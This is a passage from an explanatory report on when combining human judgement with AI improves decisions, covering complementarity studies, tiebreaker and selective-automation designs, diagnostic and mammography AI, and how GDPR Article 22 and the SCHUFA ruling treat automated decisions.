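Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which supports the suggestion from 2024. Experiments with explanations also showed larger gains over the person alone, a pattern the earlier analysis did not find. Neither finding shows causation, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

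The automated method adds some uncertainty, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step themselves and a second AI did the larger check. They also excluded work that had not been peer reviewed. Peer review takes months or years, so many of the experiments must have used models much weaker than those available in late 2026. A stronger model raises the score that the pair has to beat, so there is no obvious reason to expect complementarity to become easier.

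### Did people have a chance to learn?

Perhaps participants did badly because they had no way to find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. In the typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice or feedback.

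The reanalysis compares results with and without feedback, again measured against the better of the two.

| | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

This would explain why giving people explanations has had disappointing results. A highlighted word or a list of reasons shows people how the AI reached its answer, but they can't learn which reasons go with mistakes until they see some outcomes. Until then, an explanation may just make a wrong answer more convincing.

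The evidence is thin, though. The most encouraging figure, +0.30, comes from 24 results, and its range includes zero. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in some other way that helped. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test this directly. In three studies with records of every answer, they found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time only when the task gave them a useful signal to learn from.

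Many public decisions offer poor conditions for learning. A caseworker who wrongly refuses Reyes's claim will probably never find out unless Reyes appeals. If an agency tested its reviewers by mixing closed cases into their work, those cases would also help the reviewers learn when to trust the software, as long as they saw the right answer after each one.

### Two independent judgements and a tiebreaker

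Another approach does not ask people to evaluate the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied one such arrangement, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers compared this tiebreaker arrangement with ordinary AI advice, using 10 existing datasets with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, detecting deepfakes, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled improvement of 4.45 points.

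The researchers simulated the tiebreaks using answers that people had given without AI. They combined every possible pair of people with the AI's recorded answer, calculated what each combination would have decided, and compared the results with the recorded decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

The improvement came from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people who received the advice adopted it only 34% of the time. An independent second person sided with the correct AI 71% of the time. People are reluctant to give up an answer they have already reached, whereas the second person has no earlier answer to defend. (For four of the datasets, the researchers had to infer how often people changed their minds by comparing separate groups with and without advice, so the 34% is partly an estimate.)

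The same stubbornness helps when the AI is wrong. People who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time despite the AI's bad advice, while the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice, and where the AI was right, it was about 10 points more accurate. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

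Stubbornness may also partly explain why pairs lose most when the AI is stronger. If people in the bird and hotel-review experiment had changed their minds at these rates, and their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have got 81% of the birds and 63% of the reviews right. That would have matched their accuracy without help on the birds but fallen 10 points below the AI's on the reviews. People who are usually right lose little accuracy by sticking to their own answers. Stubbornness doesn't explain why the real participants got 90% of the birds right, so they must have had some sense of when to follow the AI.

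### Working out the accuracy

If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, a short formula gives the accuracy of the tiebreaker arrangement. Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right, on a question with two possible answers. Then

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person agrees with the first person. The last covers cases where the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right.

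The table shows this calculation for 10,000 cases in which a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 77%. The AI advice column uses the rates from the datasets, in which people adopt correct opposing advice 34% of the time and resist wrong advice 80% of the time.

| First person | AI | Cases | Correct with AI advice | Correct with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5,390 | 5,390 | 5,390 |
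| Right | Wrong | 1,610 | 1,288 | 1,127 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,310 | 785 | 1,617 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 690 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 7,463 | 8,134 |

With a tiebreaker, about 81% of the decisions are correct, which is better than the person or the AI alone. With AI advice, about 75% are correct, which is better than the person alone but not the AI alone. The second person has to judge the 3,920 cases in the middle two rows, about 39% of the total.

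In practice, people and AI tend to get the same cases wrong, such as a blurred photograph of a mole. In the ten datasets, the first person and the AI were both wrong in about 10% of cases, not the 7% in the table, and the second person caught the AI's mistakes 47% of the time, not 70%. Adding up the published averages, the tiebreaker arrangement is roughly 77% accurate, no better than the AI alone.

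This calculation is rough and hides differences between datasets, but it changes how to interpret the 4.45 points. The arrangement clearly beat AI advice, but by the stricter comparison the average result was about even.

The formula also shows when people stop being useful as a check. Two people can overrule the AI only if both disagree with it. This helps when they are right and the AI is wrong, which happens with probability h² × (1 − a), and hurts when they are wrong and the AI is right, which happens with probability (1 − h)² × a. If each person is right 70% of the time, overruling helps more often than it hurts only when the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, that limit is lower.

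One of the datasets was far beyond that limit. An AI detected fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, while people managed 51%. The formula gives the tiebreaker arrangement an accuracy of only about 70%. Following the AI more often would have helped far more here than getting a second opinion.

### What the tiebreaker costs

The second person had to step in for between 22% (book reviews) and 49% (hotel reviews) of cases. Suppose a benefits agency gets 1,000 claims and a proper review takes 48 minutes. The first round takes 800 hours, and if 39% of the claims need a tiebreaker, the second round adds more than 300 hours. The first caseworker can't save time by starting from the software's answer, because the method works only if they don't see it.

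The comparison with AI advice is slightly uneven because each advised decision used one person, while each tiebreaker decision used about 1.3 on average. An agency might improve advised decisions by spending the same extra hours on them, for instance by having a colleague review cases where the caseworker rejects the advice. The datasets can't show how much of the 4.45 points would then remain.

Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break ties, so that they see only the disputed cases. Their results support this. For the least accurate third of people, a tiebreaker from the most accurate third gave results 17 points better than AI advice. With a tiebreaker who was also from the least accurate third, results were about a point worse than with AI advice. An agency that let whoever was available break ties could therefore lose the whole benefit.

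The tiebreaker arrangement usually beat AI advice even when people also saw the AI's explanation. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two, and worse in three, all involving hotel reviews.

A live trial might give better or worse results. The first person might take less care if they know that a colleague will settle any dispute. The tiebreaker, knowing that the case was disputed, might read it more closely than the people in the datasets did. In Reyes's case, the arrangement would help if only the caseworker or only the software noticed the surgeon's remark about sitting. If both went by the physiotherapist's note that she walks well, they would agree on a refusal and no tiebreaker would review the case.

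### When the machine is far ahead

The AI in those ten datasets was mostly a little better than the people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a much larger gap, in results published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, argue about them and choose which questions to ask or tests to order. The system worked through 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a separate set of more typical emergency cases.

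| | Difficult journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% | 47% |

An earlier version from 2025 reported 85.5% for the system and 20% for 21 physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, which is not how doctors work. The 2026 study partly answers this objection. Park (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네*, writes that physicians without reference materials scored 22%, so textbooks and internet searches added 14 points but left physicians 47 points behind the system. Park also reports an objection that still stands, that the physicians were generalists, whereas in a hospital such cases go to specialists or teams.

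These scores are for the system and the physicians working separately. They don't cover the arrangement most hospitals would want, in which the AI proposes a diagnosis and a physician makes the final decision. But they allow a rough estimate of how much the physician could add.

The AI is wrong in 17 of every 100 difficult cases. If the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the physician alone would get about six of those 17 right. A physician who knew exactly when to overrule the AI would therefore raise the accuracy from 83% to 89%. But in about 53 of the 100 cases, the AI is right and the physician alone would be wrong. A physician who overruled the AI in a random tenth of their disagreements would therefore lose about five correct diagnoses and gain less than one.

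If the physician changed their mind only as often as the people in the tiebreaker study, the pair would get about 53% right. Augmentation would be large, at 17 points over the physician alone, but the pair would still be 30 points less accurate than the AI alone. Physicians who knew the system's record would probably defer to it more, but the more they defer, the closer their final say comes to just approving the AI's decision.

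A little evidence comes from actual reviewers. The panel judged that the physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better, which doesn't suggest that physicians can easily pick out the few cases where a strong AI is wrong.

### Where a person could still add something

The value of adding a person's judgement to a machine's depends less on how often the person is right overall than on how often they are right when the machine is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues measured this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,586 questions on areas including specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while a majority of the people answering each question was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

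Perfect choice between the two answers would therefore have reached about 78%. The best the researchers managed, by using each side's stated confidence to choose, was 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone. The model was about equally confident when it was right and when it was wrong, so its confidence gave little clue. (Choosing which cases to hand to a person is a subject in itself.)

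In another test, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model. The test had 122 questions, so their lead over the model amounts to less than one question. People improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions, and showed no clear gain where the model was wrong.

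Those participants were given the same question as the model and usually had less knowledge to draw on. A physician who sees the patient may have information that the software lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for such information in the records of 2,893 people who came to an emergency room with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide which of them to admit to hospital. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts, such as whether the person has liver disease.

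The researchers grouped the patients by score and found that, at most scores, those whom physicians had admitted were more likely to come to harm than the others. Patients with the same score have the same predicted risk, so the physicians must have been using other information, such as how ill the person looked. They were adding this information even though the score was about as accurate as they were overall.

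That is a better basis for giving humans the final say than a general belief in experience. It also suggests a narrower job for the physician, which is to distinguish between patients the software can't tell apart. But the finding is about a score built from nine facts. Software that used the physician's notes would have much of the same information, so the physician's advantage might shrink to what they see but don't write down.

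In Microsoft's simulation, the physicians had no such advantage because there was no patient to examine. The comparison may therefore understate what a physician at the bedside would contribute. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could show whether this matters if it records physicians' own diagnoses before they see the AI's, and their decisions afterwards.

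### What the accuracy figure leaves out

A diagnosis is only part of a medical decision. In a different study in *Science*, an AI had also outperformed doctors, but its task was "not real-time decision-making or patient management", as AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. A patient with a correctly diagnosed cancer still has to choose between an operation and a milder treatment, and the right choice depends partly on what they are willing to go through.

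Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Mistaking a heart attack for indigestion counts the same as mistaking one harmless rash for another, though only the first is likely to kill someone. A physician who made the AI slightly less accurate overall could still be worth having if they caught the dangerous errors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients, so it can't show whether MAI-DxO's wrong answers were harmless.

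Staff may also lose skills, and no single experiment would measure that loss. Berger and colleagues worry that people who always get the AI's answer will gradually become worse at judging cases themselves. Their tiebreaker arrangement keeps people in practice because everyone has to reach an answer unaided. A hospital that let physicians approve the AI's diagnoses might see no drop in accuracy for years, then discover during a system failure that its younger doctors had rarely diagnosed a difficult case on their own.

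## Which cases should be automated, and which given to a person?

An organisation can use selective automation, in which software decides some cases and passes the rest to a person, as the VA's death-benefit software did. The cases that the software decides take no staff time, whereas in the tiebreaker arrangement a person judges every case.

The idea is much older than language models. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces it to Chow's rejection rule, under which a classifier abstains when its prediction is too uncertain. But an organisation also needs to know how accurate its staff would be on the same cases. If software is 90% sure of an answer and the staff would get 97% of such cases right, the staff should decide them. Similarly, *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves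 that no fixed rule for combining calibrated predictions is reliable in every setting unless it always follows the same party. This holds even when one party is very confident.

### The threshold rule

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, work out where to draw the line for questions with two possible answers. Their example is checking whether a statement is true or false. They use two quantities:

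- x is the AI's calibrated probability that the statement is true. Of the statements with an x of 80%, 80% are true.
- V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The person can also use their own knowledge and look things up.

If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer. It is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false", so its accuracy is max(x, 1 − x). To get as many correct answers as possible, an organisation should automate a case when max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and otherwise give it to a person.

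In an invented example, an AI rates each of 100 statements 90% likely to be true. Automation answers "true" every time and gets 90 right. If people who see the AI's rating get 82 right, automation is better by eight. The AI rates each of another 100 statements 55% likely to be true. Automation gets 55 right, so if people get 64 right, they should decide.

The first half of this example should be impossible if people weigh the evidence correctly. Anyone who sees "90%" can answer "true" every time and be right as often as the AI, and any useful research of their own should make them more accurate. Automation therefore improves accuracy only if people make poor use of the number they see, though it could save time either way.

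To find V(x), researchers show people the AI's probabilities and count how often those people are right at each probability. The researchers can then calculate how well any division of the cases would work without trying it. This assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or how it is worded on the screen.

### The fact-checking experiment

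In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 American adults check 30 statements each. The statements came from a database of about 42,000 that annotators had written from Wikipedia, 65% of them true. The AI was GPT-4o, then a leading model, without internet access. The researchers measured how much more likely it was to produce "true" than "false" as its next word, then used the known answers to convert this into a calibrated probability.

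Participants saw the probability beside a link to a Google search, and they could use any other source. They got 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize. After each statement, they learned the right answer.

People classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and the AI alone would have classified 73.3% correctly. But when the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than automation. They did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, so the best policy was to automate those statements and give people the rest.

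The second stage tested this prediction in September 2024. Another 2,000 people each checked eight statements under each of five policies. The researchers had set the policies that August in a public plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), so they couldn't pick favourable ones afterwards.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
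|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only that 57% of the statements they get are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three rough probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

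Selective automation did best. It beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, and people who decided every case with the AI's help by 2.6, when the AI's probability was shown on screen. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gain over full automation is still modest. People spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones. An organisation with 1,000 statements would pay for about five and a half hours of work to get 16 more of them right.

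Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's probabilities for these statements were close to 50%, so they gave people little information. Hiding them cut the average time to 16 seconds per statement, because the best cut-offs for that policy automate slightly more statements.

The AI's help was much more useful to people who had to judge every statement, raising their accuracy by 3.5 points. These people also saw the statements on which the AI was confident, where its probability is informative. The three rough probabilities worked as well as the exact one. Without help, people were only slightly more accurate than the 65% they would have got by always answering "true".

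All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the results, which is good support for the assumption behind V(x). One of the largest misses was for people without help, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people.

### Why people did worse than the number on the screen

Participants were overconfident. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they marked as certainly false and 16% of those they marked as certainly true.

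A person can end up ignoring good advice for two reasons, either because they undervalue the advice or because they overvalue their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues tell these apart with a formula for how people combine the two:

log-odds of the answer = b × log-odds from the AI + c × log-odds from the person's own evidence.

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the weights b and c should both be 1. The researchers estimated a b of 0.8 and a c of 1.6 for their participants. In an earlier study of professional radiologists, Agarwal and another team found a b of 0.26 and a c of 0.87.

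Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4 to 1 in favour, while a person's own search suggests odds of 3 to 1 against. Multiplying the odds gives 4 to 3 in favour, so the right answer is "probably true". The table shows the result of applying the estimated weights to the same evidence.

| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Resulting probability of "true" |
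|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 57% |
| Fact-checking participants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 34% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 36% |

Both groups would reject the AI's answer and be wrong more often than right, but for opposite reasons. The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly enough weight and exaggerated what their own search had shown. The radiologists judged their own evidence about right and largely disregarded the AI. In a fuller analysis of the fact-checkers, curing overconfidence would have added 1.7 points to their accuracy, out of a possible 2.2, while curing their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. (The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and it needs more assumptions than the main results.)

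To improve its staff's decisions, an organisation has to know which bias the staff have. Telling the fact-checkers how good the AI is would have achieved little. Feedback didn't correct their bias either, at least not within 40 statements, although the reanalysis described earlier suggested that people need feedback to learn when to follow an AI.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the AI's confidence, for instance by displaying 100% whenever the true figure is above 75%, would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the displayed numbers. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below accuracy with the true figures displayed.

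Participants also put in less effort when they had the AI's probability. They spent 45 seconds on a statement instead of 48, and used an outside source for 63% of statements instead of 69%. Effort fell most when the AI's confidence was highest. In the first stage, participants spent about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave a probability of 50%.

This did little harm, because the quality of people's own evidence fell noticeably only on statements that the AI rated below 25%, which were rare. People can sensibly spend less time on a question that the AI has almost certainly got right, as long as they then accept its answer, but some still overruled it, and that caused the damage.

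### What a better model changes

GPT-4o was out of date by 2026, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in the middle of that year, and let it search the web. They needed no new participants because the rule uses only the new model's probabilities and the V(x) they had already measured. The figures below are predictions for a sample of 5,000 statements.

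| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Gain from selective automation over AI alone (before rounding) | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still get about one statement in seven. But most of these are near the edge of the 33–69% range, where a person is barely better than the AI, so the gain almost disappears.

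The second row may matter more to an organisation that insists on a human decision in every case. In this sample, that policy was slightly more accurate than full automation with GPT-4o, but it would be 3.4 points less accurate with the newer model. This is because people now have many more correct answers to overrule, not because they have become worse.

Even the remaining 0.4 points are doubtful. The calculation assumes that people do equally well on statements with the same probability, whichever model assigned it. But GPT-4o may have been unsure about a statement only because it couldn't look it up, and a person with Google can. A statement that GPT-5.6 Sol is still unsure about after a web search is probably hard for that person too.

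The answer key is another problem. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the model's apparent errors by hand and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, the model's real error rate is nearer 5% than 14%. Twenty is a small sample, but a key with this many faults can't reliably measure a difference of 0.4 points.

### Showing evidence instead of a probability

A caseworker with an algorithm-prepared summary gets much more than a number, so a V(x) measured with probabilities cannot predict how well they will use the summary. Agarwal and colleagues leave this kind of communication to future research.

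In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared an AI fact-checker with groups of online workers at Google DeepMind. Both checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI, which could use a search engine, judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority answer from the groups was correct for 80.6%.

The researchers gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The AI got 60.5% of these right and people got 71.3%, so dividing the work raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off for giving among the best results on these same sentences. Agarwal and colleagues avoided that problem by fixing their cut-offs before the second stage.

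Jain and colleagues then varied what the workers could see. Search results with selected quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. The quotations helped when the AI's own verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence made people rely on the AI too much. They did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, and the overall improvement was no longer statistically significant.

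Evidence can still help on cases where a probability is nearly useless, because the sources behind an uncertain verdict may contain the answer even if the AI couldn't work it out. This is a reason for a benefits agency to give staff a summary with quotations and no suggested outcome on the claims sent to them.

With evidence on screen and several workers per sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Comparing this with 89.3% isn't quite fair, because the workers who saw evidence took part later and many had probably had more practice. By a third round, individuals working without assistance had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Showing individuals evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. An agency that tests its screen on new staff may therefore need to test it again a year later.

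### Does the software know which cases are hard?

Selective automation depends on the AI's confidence indicating how likely it is to be right. GPT-5-mini's confidence indicated little about this in the study described earlier, so the confidence of a model like it is a poor basis for choosing which cases to automate.

Calibration can correct a model whose confidence ratings are consistently too high. If 80% of the answers it rates at 95% are correct, the agency can replace every 95% with 80%. But the agency needs cases with known answers, and it has to repeat the calibration when the caseload changes. Asylum and disability claims, unlike statements from Wikipedia, don't come with known answers. An agency could have a panel of experts redecide a sample of claims, but it would then be calibrating the model to the panel's opinions, including its mistakes.

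The software's estimates can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Among claims it rates as 90% likely to succeed, 95% of those from people with back injuries might succeed, but only 70% of those from people with a rare disease. An agency that never checks the rare-disease claims separately would automate too many of them.

Even perfectly calibrated software could wrongly refuse Anna Reyes's claim. Suppose it overlooks the surgeon's remark about sitting and gives her claim a 4% chance of meeting the test. That is well inside the automatic range, so the claim is refused without anyone looking at it. This is consistent with perfect calibration, because four in every 100 claims given a 4% chance do meet the test. The method sends people only the claims that the software scores as uncertain, so it misses valid claims with very low scores. The agency would still need to check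 a sample of the automatic refusals to find such mistakes.

### Would professionals do better?

Both fact-checking studies used online workers without specialist training. Experts should have a higher V(x), so they would get more cases under the rule. An experienced caseworker might do better than the software on all but the most clear-cut claims.

But experts don't always use an AI well. In Krass's (2025) interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring describes the study of more than 225 participants that produced the radiologists' weights. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, yet seeing its assessments did not improve their average accuracy. The assessments made them more accurate when the AI was confident, but less accurate when it was uncertain. Moehring explains that they treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both relied on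 the same X-ray and much of their information overlapped.

On uncertain cases, the AI's assessment was useless to the fact-checkers and harmful to the radiologists. Both results favour dividing cases between people and AI over combining their judgements. The abstract of the radiology study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concludes that unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, the best design assigns cases "either to humans or to AI, but rarely to a human" with AI help.

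### When one mistake is worse than the other

Like the accuracy figures for diagnosis, the fact-checking rule counts every error equally. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proposes setting the thresholds according to how serious each kind of error is.

The rule still works if the agency compares expected costs instead of accuracy. Let x now be the chance that a claimant qualifies for a benefit, R the cost of a wrongful refusal, and A the cost of a wrongful award. The expected costs are:

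- automatic refusal: x × R
- automatic award: (1 − x) × A
- a caseworker who gets 20% of claims wrong, whatever x is: 0.2 × [x × R + (1 − x) × A], plus the cost of their time.

The agency picks the cheapest option for each claim. With invented costs, the thresholds come out as follows.

| | Refuse automatically if x is below | Award automatically if x is above |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad, staff time free | 20% | 80% |
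| Wrongful refusal nine times as bad, staff time free | 2.7% | 31% |
| The same, and each review costs a tenth as much as a wrongful award | 4.1% | 27% |

If Reyes's claim has an x of 10%, it is refused automatically under the first row and goes to a caseworker under the other two. Including the cost of staff time moves both thresholds inwards, so fewer claims go to people.

Under the second row, the agency would also automatically award benefits to claimants with a 35% chance of qualifying, about two thirds of whom don't qualify. That follows from the costs, but it would amount to changing the eligibility rules, which an agency shouldn't do through a software setting. The agency could keep the very low threshold for refusals and leave the threshold for awards at 80%, but it would then have to pay staff to handle more claims.

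### Automating the low-risk mammograms

Breast cancer screening shows how this works when some errors are much worse than others. Most scans are normal, yet in some European programmes two radiologists read every one. In a prospective study in *Nature Medicine*, an AI closed the cases it rated as low risk without a person reading the scans. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the scans.

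The study's abstract, reproduced in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, reports that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. The programme found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. The extra cancers must have come from the scans that radiologists still read with AI support, since none could be found in scans left unread. The programme also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, and the researchers could not show that its recall rate was acceptably close to that of ordinary screening. Finding one more cancer per 1,000 women may well be worth the extra tests, but a measure of accuracy alone can't settle whether it is.

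*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* calculated what would happen if nobody read the 56.7% of scans that the AI had tagged as normal. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI, and called back 15% fewer women. Radiologists already spent a median of only 16 seconds on each of these scans, compared with 30 on those the AI left unclassified, so automating them would reduce reading time by less than 56.7%.

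When scans are closed automatically, any cancers in them are missed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which found that a similar system could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. In a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 16 missed cancers for every 100,000 women screened. If every error counted equally, these misses would lower the programme's accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points, so they would have almost no effect on the threshold rule.

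## When does the law treat a decision as made by a person?

If Anna Reyes lived in the European Union, her rights after a refusal would depend partly on whether a person had made the decision. The main rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously.

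An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for sensitive information such as Reyes's medical records. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

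A caseworker's signature can therefore remove several protections. Reyes could still appeal and request her data, but the agency would no longer need a law that authorises automated refusals, and Article 22 would not entitle her to have a person review the refusal. She would lose these protections even if the caseworker had read only a summary that left out the surgeon's remark about sitting.

### When a score is the decision

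In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited how much a person's signature affects whether a decision counts as made by a person. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplies information and that its clients make the decisions.

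The court disagreed. Article 22 applies when automated processing alone produces a decision that significantly affects someone. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a score, and SCHUFA's software had calculated this one automatically. As for the effect, a German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is low. The court concluded that calculating the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

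The court wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the lender couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Under the ruling, SCHUFA may calculate such scores only if one of the exceptions applies. The German court doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

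Under this test, whether a score counts as a decision can depend on whether lenders nearly always follow it. Agreement rates therefore matter more in law than as a measure of good oversight. For example, the Spanish police agree with VioGén 95% of the time, which is close to the kind of fact that decided the SCHUFA case.

### Could a summary be a decision too?

A lender or agency that uses scores can count how often a low score leads to a refusal. An agency can't make a similar count for a summary that names no outcome, such as two pages of medical history, because the caseworker has no suggested outcome to follow. Measuring a summary's influence requires an experiment like the one with medical students.

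Two parts of the court's reasoning might still apply to summaries. The judges refused to treat the score as a "preparatory act" when the later decision depended heavily on it. Article 22 also expressly includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or reliability. A summary that describes Reyes's mobility as "improving" arguably evaluates her health. It is harder to call a summary an evaluation if it quotes the surgeon and the physiotherapist side by side.

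But the gap that worried the court is smaller here. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas an agency that summarises its own files also makes the decision, so it can't send Reyes elsewhere for an explanation. A caseworker who weighs the evidence also contributes much more than a bank employee who checks whether a score is high enough.

The ruling therefore probably doesn't cover a summary that only reports the evidence. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a summary that includes a conclusion on part of the legal test, if caseworkers never recheck that conclusion. The VA's tool gives caseworkers such a conclusion when it reports that a requirement "has been satisfied".

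The table applies this reasoning to the five designs for Reyes's claim. Only the row on risk scores is close to what the court decided.

| Design | Does Article 22 apply to her refusal? |
|---|---|
| Summary without an outcome | Probably not, unless it evaluates her and caseworkers rarely look beyond it |
| Risk score | Yes, if an unfavourable score nearly always leads to a refusal |
| Recommendation | Yes, if caseworkers approve nearly all of them without real thought |
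| Automatic decision with review | Yes, unless a reviewer properly considered her case |
| End-to-end automation | Yes |

When a person reviews automatic decisions, two claimants on the same weekly list could have different rights because the reviewer opened only one of their cases. Neither claimant could tell this from the letter.

### What counts as meaningful involvement?

The UK inherited Article 22 but rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

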